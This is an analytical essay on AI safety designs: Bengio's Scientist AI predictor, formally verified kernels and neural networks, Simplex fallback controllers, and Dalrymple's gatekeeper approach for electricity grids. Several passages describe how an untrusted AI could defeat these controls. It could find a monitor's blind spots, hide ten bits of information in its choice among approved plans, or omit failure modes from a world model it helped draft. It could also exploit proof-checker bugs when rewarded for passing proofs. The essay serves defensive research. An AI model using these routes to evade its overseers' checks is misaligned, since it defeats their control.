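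Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer must state its reasons in sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences determine the result. If the reasons do not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because it does not cover beliefs that cannot be put into words. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, leaving no stated reasons to inspect.

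To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, they take the choice of answer away from the Predictor. A published figure q is consistent if the Predictor would still give it after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

The "do" means that publication is treated as an outside intervention, not as evidence about the world. In the bank example, 2% and 99% are both consistent, so the scaffold must choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. A rule that prefers the less harmful future would publish 2%. Other questions have no consistent answer. For example, a flood warning that forecasts deaths may lead people to leave the town, which makes the forecast wrong. In such cases the scaffold can publish the figure that is closest to the prediction given its own publication.

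This removes the Predictor's reward for ruining the bank, but the scaffold now chooses between futures, so the people who write its rules have real power. The method also requires accurately evaluating what would happen if the system said something else, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Historical records contain little direct evidence about this, since each forecast was published in only one version. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

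### Whether anyone can measure C_bad

Bengio and colleagues state that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Their theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so C_bad could still be too large for the bound to be useful. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 10¹², the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

To estimate R_shell by sampling, researchers would need untrained networks that already predict as well as trained ones, and these almost never arise by chance. They could instead train many Predictors and count the dangerous ones. By the 3/T rule, 300 training runs without a dangerous Predictor would show only that the probability is below about 1% per run. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion such runs. The definition of "dangerous" also refers to a posterior that nobody can calculate, so testers would have to use a substitute.

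Experiments could more easily disprove the paper's claims than prove them. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, where finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could also check whether the signals that guide training, such as the gradients used to adjust the network, predict which Predictors are dangerous. A strong link would suggest that C_bad is large. But a failed search would not show that either number is tiny, so the case for a very low bound has to rest on arguments about structure.

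The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. As training continues without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result is little help in deciding whether to release a Predictor after a finite amount of training.

### A predictor inside a loop that acts

In April 2026, Bengio explained to the podcast host Rob Wiblin how to turn the Predictor into an agent. A program can use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the best one. Much the same small change turns Karnofsky's tool into an agent.

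Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. The difference is still useful because the goal is in program code, where an auditor can read and change it, while an ordinary agent's goals may be hidden in its network. But this benefit lasts only while training ignores what the loop achieves. Training the Predictor on the loop's successes would reward it for outcomes, which the design was meant to prevent.

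Search can cause harm even if the Predictor never changes. Suppose the Predictor mistakenly rates one harmful plan in a million as both safe and unusually effective. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly never encounter such an error. A program that scores a million harmful plans has a 63% chance of encountering at least one, and will probably carry out that plan because of its high score. Uncoordinated errors can therefore lead to harm, because the search selects plans with high scores.

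The same problem affects the division of labour within Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates ideas doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator checks its work. This is true only if the generator rarely finds the estimator's blind spots, and a more powerful generator will find more of them.

Bengio told Wiblin that he had extended the mathematics to an agent with the same kind of guarantees. The July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

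### Evidence and performance so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of the Predictor. It did list an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The experiment is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it does not show whether Scientist AI works.

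That page therefore contains no measurements to compare with an ordinary language model's accuracy, speed or cost. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nonetheless claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, on the grounds that one training target serves both aims. A Predictor could still be less capable than an ordinary model built with the same money.

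Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization adds information without removing any, so a good Predictor could in principle do everything a next-word predictor does. They have not tested this. Rewriting the training data would take extra work, and averaging over many of the Explainer's proposals would take more compute per answer.

Wiblin said that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. He doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because if it were, the large companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps these companies focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

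Retraining an existing language model would be a cheaper way to test the idea, and good results would be encouraging evidence about accuracy. But the theorem would not cover the retrained model, because the paper requires the Predictor to start from a random network, and a language model has already learned to imitate people.

Outside critics have drawn on older arguments about tools and oracles. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post that appears to respond to an earlier LawZero paper, warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail in the 2026 design could withhold that answer, but only if the designated harms include those the new agent might later cause.

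The post also argues that a system that cannot act will struggle to learn what causes what, because correlations alone are not enough. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a reader can learn about causes from the results of a clinical trial without ever having treated a patient, and the Predictor's data would include many such results. Science still needs new experiments, though, and in LawZero's design people or the scaffold would have to run them.

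According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic essay by Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero will first use the Predictor to estimate the harm that other AI systems' actions might cause and to block the riskiest actions. An agent more capable than the Predictor might disguise the purpose of an action, and a single mistaken approval could allow a catastrophe. A developer that can tolerate only a very low failure rate would therefore need either to measure how often the Predictor errs in this role or to add a safeguard that works even when the Predictor is wrong.

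## Verified components and simple fallback controllers

A safeguard against an AI model's mistakes should work independently of the model and be simple enough for engineers to check in full. Formal verification makes such a check possible for small programs.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a kernel (the small core of an operating system). It controls which programs may use which parts of the computer's memory and hardware, so a faulty program cannot damage another that it has no permission to access.

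The kernel's developers wrote a specification of about 4,900 lines describing what each kernel operation should do, and implemented it in 8,700 lines of C. They then proved that the C code can only behave in ways the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

The proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel, which may be faulty or malicious, so its guarantee is the same for an AI agent as for a calculator app. But the kernel only enforces the permissions that people set. If an operator gives an agent write access to a company's live database, even a correct kernel will let the agent delete the data.

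Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. Verification uncovered 144 defects in the code, in addition to the 16 found through student projects and work on a second type of processor before verification began in earnest.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors), about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a developer must leave them out or verify the software that drives them. A separate proof that secrets do not leak ignores timing, although a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The team has removed one early assumption on some processors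 by also checking the machine code that the compiler produces.

A company that installs seL4 doesn't automatically get all this. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that the proofs don't cover every kernel configuration, and that isolation also depends on how designers build and initialise the rest of the system.

The proof gives an assessor much less to doubt, but it does not establish a failure rate. Nobody has shown that the chance of a false assumption is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

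### Where verified software still fails

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
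| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol faults. That is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and mature unverified systems have many faults of this kind. The 16 faults they did find were mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code, so they built a toolkit to test that code, and it detected 13 of the 16. The three programs were research prototypes, and a commercial team might have tested the connecting code more thoroughly.

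Verified cryptography has similar weaknesses. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two related libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. A proof cannot catch an error that appears in both the code and the specification, because it only checks that the two match.

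Cryspen, the company behind the libraries, defends the method in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. It cites HACL*, an older verified library with about 135,000 lines of generated code, which has had only "several bugs" in nine years of use.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent experiment on a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The blogger kirancodes had another AI agent test the program with malformed files. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, and it could also crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

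The pattern is encouraging for a small safeguard, but less so for an AI agent with a web browser, a file system and 50 other tools. An assumption can fail at each connection, and the agent has many more connections than the safeguard.

### Proving a property of a neural network

Engineers can explain the purpose of each line of a kernel's code, but they can learn little from a neural network's code about what the network will do, because that depends on numbers set by training. The network is still a calculation, though, so a program can put limits on its result.

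The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built a version of it from 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and produces one of five outputs: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property requires, in effect, that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

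Those ranges contain infinitely many combinations of inputs. To cover them all, a verifier feeds whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons:

a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  output = a + b

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier first estimates that the output lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It therefore splits the range of x in half. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0, and when x is between −1 and 0, a is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both halves. The two halves cover every possible x, which completes the proof.

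If an estimate stays too loose, the verifier keeps splitting. It may instead find an input that breaks the property, which engineers can confirm by running the network on it. The difficulty is that each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers use tighter estimates to rule out most of these at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest. Its ACAS Xu test had 186 queries, each pairing one property with one network. In the original research, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

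| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 186 of 186 settled |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Wording of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 settled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to every pixel | 200 of 200 reported proved |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

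Transformers are the type of network behind language models, but the ones in the contest had only two or three layers. A language model with 76 billion parameters is a million times larger. A tool called ACT proved all 200 cases on these small transformers, while the contest's overall winner proved only 123. ACT's perfect score needs some caution, because the test's designers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so the test could hardly reveal a tool that wrongly reported a proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one.

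Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the contest classified 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A similar network, tested with changes of up to 8 parts in 255, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly, but without such proofs.

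### Why safe language is harder to specify

One sentence is enough to specify the ACAS Xu property because its inputs are physical measurements and its forbidden output is one of five options. "Never help anyone build a weapon" is just as short, but nobody can specify exactly which requests it covers. People can phrase the same request in countless ways, split it over several conversations or hide it in a story. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner can also send identical messages, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who asked and what they already know.

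The sentence classifiers in the contest show how far researchers have got with verification. For each sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, the designers generated rewordings that kept the meaning. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The tools then checked whether a tiny network gave the same classification everywhere in the smallest box containing all of that sentence's lists. They proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

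Even a successful proof here covers less than it seems to. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and nothing is proved about the much larger model that produces the numbers. The proof also covers only how a system classifies a question, not what it says in reply.

A developer could instead define harmful text as whatever a second AI model flags as harmful. This would give a precise specification, and a verifier might one day prove that a language model never produces flagged text. But every mistake in the second model would be a mistake in the specification. For now, it is more practical to leave the language model unverified and verify a simpler component that stands between it and the harm.

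### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an architecture for control systems, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a capable, unverified controller with a simple fallback controller, and a monitor selects which one acts.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from there. Before each action, the monitor uses a model of the physics to compute every state the system could reach by the next check. If all of them are recoverable, the capable controller acts. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

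Consider a delivery robot that approaches a wall at speed v, with braking power a and a delay of τ seconds before the brakes engage. It can still stop if its distance from the wall is at least:

v × τ + v² ÷ (2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 12 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes before the clear distance ahead falls below 12 metres, regardless of how good the navigation software is. If the delay were one second, the robot would need 20 metres.

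The safety argument is short. The system starts in a recoverable state. An action that the monitor allows leads to another recoverable state, and so does every action of the fallback. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the capable controller proposes. A catastrophe can happen only if some part of this argument is false, which gives an upper limit:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(monitor wrong) + P(switch fails) + P(fallback fails) + P(physical model wrong)

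The limit holds even if the four failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their chances. It also contains no term for the capable controller, so a developer can replace the navigation software every week without repeating the proof, provided the robot's physics stay the same.

Formal verification can make the code in the first three terms very reliable, but it cannot do the same for the last. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, a switch at exactly 12 metres comes too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, even though every line of its code may have worked as specified.

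The capable controller's quality still matters indirectly, because the switch and the fallback can fail only when the system needs them. If the controller makes the monitor intervene once per 100 hours, and one intervention in 10,000 goes wrong, the system has 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a thousand times the FAA's figure for catastrophic failure conditions. To reach 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to cut interventions to one per 100,000 hours or make each one a thousand times less likely to go wrong. Small errors in the physical model are also more likely to matter if the controller keeps operating close to the boundary.

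In 2019 Ankush Desai and colleagues tested a design of this kind with SOTER, a framework for programming robots. A simulated drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points in 104 hours. The fallback took over 109 times and avoided a possible failure, while the capable controller stayed in charge for more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each crash the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The researchers expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes.

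The recoverable set is hard to work out for machines more complicated than a braking robot. Researchers can train a neural network to represent the set, then use a verifier to check whether the system could ever leave it. One test in the 2026 competition did this for nine control tasks, each with two to six measurements describing the system's state. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. The queries included the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a real machine only to the extent that those equations describe it accurately.

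### When there is no safe state to return to

Simplex depends on having a safe state within reach and on detecting trouble early enough to get there. A delivery robot can stop, a drone can usually hover or land, and an airliner can fly level while the crew works out what to do.

An agent on the open internet may have neither. If it publishes a private document, shutting the agent down does not retrieve the copies that strangers have made. Stopping can also do damage, for example when the agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system. The monitor also has nothing like the braking formula. It would have to predict how people and other programs will respond to an email, and a harmful email may look ordinary.

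Designers can sometimes create the missing safe state. A bank could hold an agent's payments for 24 hours so that a person or program has time to notice a mistake. A company could let an agent edit only a copy of the company's records and keep the original until someone has compared the two. The monitor then only needs to check that the payment is on hold or that the original is intact, which a short program can do.

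The method slows the system down and works only for actions that someone can delay or undo. It would not help an agent that negotiates by telephone or defends a network against an attack in progress. For these jobs, a developer can restrict what the agent is able to do, but cannot rely on a fallback to repair the results.

### Cheaper proofs and the specification bottleneck

The main practical objection to formal verification used to be the labour it required. Spending twenty person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code isn't worthwhile for most companies. AI has greatly reduced the labour of formal verification in mathematics.

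In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). An earlier team of 15 people had needed six years to formalise just one major theorem on which the classification depends (韩, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 2026).

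Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust such a proof, because a much smaller program checks every step, but that program can have faults too. In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is false. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a second, independently written checker also accepted it. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, the second checker did not have Lean's fault but had a different one, which the proof also exploited. Lean's developers had a fix ready within a day of the report, but Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are very good at finding these faults.

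Two proof checkers with different faults protect well against accidental mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger faults in both. They protect less well against a prover that searches for false proofs both will accept. A developer who rewards an AI model for every proof that passes may be training it to do this.

Other false proofs are easier to catch. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short one that Lean also marked as correct. It used an optional shortcut that requires trusting more of Lean's software than usual, but the shortcut appears when a user has Lean list the proof's assumptions.

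The evidence for software is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In an early trial described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) went further in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, using AI to complete proofs about cryptographic code already in commercial use. People had written the mathematical specifications beforehand.

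Software differs most from Fermat's Last Theorem in that last step. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. The seL4 team spent about four months of one person's time on its specification and changed it some 300 times during the proof. If AI had sped up the 20 years of proof work a hundredfold, the proof would have taken about ten weeks, less time than the specification.

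A precise specification can also leave out something important. One of the main theorems about the compression program is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy that theorem too. Similarly, a household payment module that can never send more than £500 in a calendar day could send £500 at one minute to midnight and another £500 two minutes later.

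AI models can draft specifications and search them for such gaps. But if one model writes both the code and the specification, a single misunderstanding can put the same error in both, and the proof will still succeed. Someone who knows what the system is for still has to read the specification. This is realistic for a payment limit or a braking rule, but much harder for a requirement such as "cause no serious harm", which needs a mathematical model of the wider world as well as of the program.

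## Guaranteed safe AI: proving limits on a system's effects

A proof about a payment module only has to cover the module's output, because the rule concerns only the amount and the payee. For a rule against serious harm, a proof must also cover the output's effects outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proofs to those effects.

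Their framework combines a world model of the system's effects with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A third part, the verifier, puts an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable effect, assuming the world model is right:

P(specification violated | action, world model) ≤ tolerated probability

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible, a proved limit on its probability, or only an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time.

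### One action on an electricity grid

Grid control suits the framework because engineers understand the physics and can measure most of what matters. Dalrymple (2024) included it among the early uses he suggested in *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a British government research programme. The numbers in the example below are invented.

An AI controller plans power flows five minutes at a time. To save money, it proposes to send another 100 megawatts of wind power along a line that can safely carry 1,000.

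The world model predicts the effects. It needs only an upper limit on the line's flow, 760 megawatts, rather than the exact flow. It also allows for the failure of a neighbouring line, which would push up to 180 megawatts more onto this one. In any five minutes, the probability of such a failure is at most 10⁻⁵, and the probability that two neighbouring lines fail together is at most 10⁻⁹. The specification allows an overload probability of at most 10⁻⁸ per five minutes.

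The AI must submit a proof along with its plan. It cannot prove that the 100-megawatt plan is safe enough, so the plan is not carried out, and the AI tries again with 50 megawatts.

| | Add 100 megawatts | Add 50 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow with all lines working | 860 | 810 |
| Highest flow after one neighbouring line fails | 1,040 | 990 |
| Failures needed for an overload | One | Two |
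| Limit on the probability of overload | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Decision | Refuse | Release |

A grid cannot stop when the verifier rejects a plan, so the existing control program keeps running the grid until the verifier accepts one. The proof for the second plan covers only five minutes, after which the AI needs a new proof. A year has about 105,000 such periods, so if the probability of an overload is at most 10⁻⁹ in each period, it is at most about one in 10,000 per year, provided the world model is right.

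### Using a powerful AI without trusting it

Dalrymple calls the safeguard between the AI and the grid a gatekeeper. Finding a good plan and a proof of its safety may take a very large neural network, but a short program can check the proof. As with Simplex, the safety argument doesn't depend on the more capable system's intentions. People have to trust the world model, the specification, the checker and the hardware instead.

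A hostile AI could still exploit its choice among acceptable plans, perhaps to send a coded message to another system. If 1,024 plans pass, the choice can carry ten bits of information. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed plan is the only acceptable one. The AI can then give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A grid operator could come close to this by asking for the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

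Uniqueness does not protect against errors in the world model. As with a search guided by Bengio's Predictor, the plan that looks best may be one whose danger the model underestimates.

The AI would also regain influence if it helped to write the world model. Dalrymple's plan relied on AI systems to draft models from scientific papers and measurements, with human experts checking the result. If an AI left out one kind of line failure and the experts missed the omission, it could later submit a valid proof for a plan that would lead to a blackout when that failure occurred.

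### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how easy they are to build.

| Part | Weak versions | Intermediate versions | Strong versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: learned causal models, tested against human ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with physics; 5: no model, because the proof covers all possible worlds |
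| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written rules made of human-audited parts | 6: comprehensive hand-written rules; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests of increasing breadth; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: methods that would eventually cover every input | 8: a known amount left uncovered after a finite time; 9: a proved limit on failure; 10: the same, with a proof people can read |

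Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. In the grid example, the verifier is at level 9, the specification is at level 3, and the world model is at level 3 if experts audited it fully. A high score for one part cannot make up for a low score in another, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator inherits every mistake in the simulator.

Designers can mix levels within one system. They might model a sensor rigorously and treat the people around it as free to do anything within a stated range. Bengio's approach, which became Scientist AI, learns its causal models from data, so its world model would be at level 2, or at level 4 if it passed further checks.

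Dalrymple's programme accepted verifiers from level 7 to level 9, so it allowed methods below the threshold he and his co-authors had set for strong guarantees.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticises several proposals for using proofs in AI safety. He maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates claim too much. One of his objections is that even a small language model has far too many parameters for existing tools to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the gatekeeper checks the AI's output. This is a good answer, because in the grid example nobody has to prove anything about the network that produced the plan. The objection still applies to part of Dalrymple's plan, which would have turned a frontier model into a controller that a verifier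 could analyse directly.

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather have that person study the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, makes a similar point with NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software.

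Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, the statement "the flow is at most 760 megawatts" is true whether the flow is 500 or 759. A model made of such statements is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. She also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming measurements and switches control to a fallback when the two don't match.

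This works well where engineers can defend the ranges. The problem that Hatfield-Dodds describes remains, because someone must still know that the true values fall within those ranges. Suppose storms often damage two neighbouring lines together, so the true probability of a double failure is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹. The 50-megawatt plan then breaks the specification by a factor of 100, though every step of the proof is valid.

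A short formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly this uncertainty grows. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that meets the specification in the model meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a million per five minutes, the formula gives about 90% for a year on the grid. The remaining 10% is about a thousand times larger than the one in 10,000 that the proof allowed. ε would have to be about 10⁻⁹ for the two to be equal. By the 3/T rule, engineers would need some 28,000 years of correct predictions to demonstrate that from the grid's record alone. The formula is pessimistic, because many wrong predictions do no harm, and well-tested physics justifies more confidence than a record of predictions does. Even so, an extremely low proved limit provides little assurance of safety unless the evidence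 for the world model is similarly strong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. That does help an auditor. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to enforce a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This overlooks designs that need less prediction. For example, AlphaFold's developers do not have to model the internet to know that AlphaFold cannot break into a computer.

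They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one way to cause a disaster, whereas a verifier must account for all of them. People may also be unable to audit an accurate model inside a neural network.

How hard a safety guarantee is to prove depends on the specification, as a disagreement about DNA synthesis machines shows. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called proofs the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence and used a DNA synthesis machine as one example. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean a machine that proves each sequence harmless to humans, which he said would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant a much simpler machine, which would provably make only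 sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

Ammann defends a more ambitious check, in which a program would test whether each protein a virus could produce can help the virus enter a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Feldman and Feldman found that AlphaFold 3 and similar tools miss many known interactions between viruses and their hosts. Ammann's proposal therefore calls for a research programme in biology, unlike the engineering task that Omohundro describes in his reply.

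### Measuring the starting point

Dickson also objects that a proof about the real world needs detailed and complete data about the starting situation. Ammann replies that only a model that makes exact predictions needs such data. The grid's world model needed an upper limit on the flow, which ordinary meters can supply.

However, wider ranges can force the gatekeeper to refuse more plans. If the operators knew only that the flow was below 900 megawatts, a single line failure could take the total to 1,130 under the 50-megawatt plan, so the gatekeeper would have to refuse that plan too. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties also grow. If an error of 1% doubles at every step, it exceeds 100% after seven steps, and the range no longer rules out anything useful.

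Ammann accepts this limit. She thinks the framework best suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dalrymple's plan likewise restricted early applications to problems that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". The critics and defenders mostly agree about this limit on where the method works.

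### Specifying harm where people are involved

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm from a chatbot's advice, unlike an overload, is hard to define. Requiring the chatbot not to give advice it "believes" to be harmful would depend on solving the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model believes. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal use but fail when a capable system optimises against it.

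Dalrymple's plan includes a more careful definition for controllers, which limits the probability that someone is harmed with the AI in control but would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. On a grid, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the existing control program in charge. For a chatbot, the comparison is much less clear, since the user might have asked a doctor, searched the internet or given up.

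Ammann first replies that a gatekeeper needs only a list of states to avoid in one setting, not a theory of human values. In some designs, it needs only to keep the system in states from which a fallback controller can recover it. She adds that AI tools can search a specification for gaps and that people can inspect and dispute a written rule. Her reply is convincing for machinery, but she says the framework is not a promising way to build safe chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

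That concession matters because Ammann's intended subjects include AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. One reader asked how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the number. A gatekeeper can avoid the issue by sending approved commands straight to a machine, but not when the AI's job is to explain something to a person.

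In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "vaporware" and complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show it is feasible, then cite the dangers of powerful general AI to show it is important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow gatekeepers could together protect power, water and software, leaving an uncontrolled AI or a human attacker with fewer ways to do harm. This would make society more resilient but would not make a general agent safe.

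### Proofs that expire

A proof about a machine can stop applying when a part wears out or the machine's surroundings change. Dickson expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover short periods at best. He also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

Short periods are acceptable on a grid because the AI can submit a new proof every five minutes, and each proof only has to show that the fallback could still take over at the end of its period. The method is less useful for an action that no fallback can undo, such as releasing a microbe, because the action's effects continue after the proof has expired.

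Ammann proposes using cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering to match a proof to a machine. These could show that nobody has replaced an approved controller, but engineers would have to keep inspecting an electrical transformer installed 30 years ago to check that it still behaves as described in the world model.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring a system in use but says it would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on a world model, monitoring is needed to check whether the model is still accurate.

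### ARIA's plan to build a gatekeeper

Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government. It has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, use machine learning to produce controllers that could pass the checks, and run trials in real industries. To succeed, the programme had to show that a gatekeeper could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field and be worth billions of pounds if widely used.

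Dalrymple also had a political aim. He thought competing developers might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He guessed that people then expected the research to take 30 years and the restricted systems to earn 3%. A successful demonstration might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would be enough to make cooperation rational in his model.

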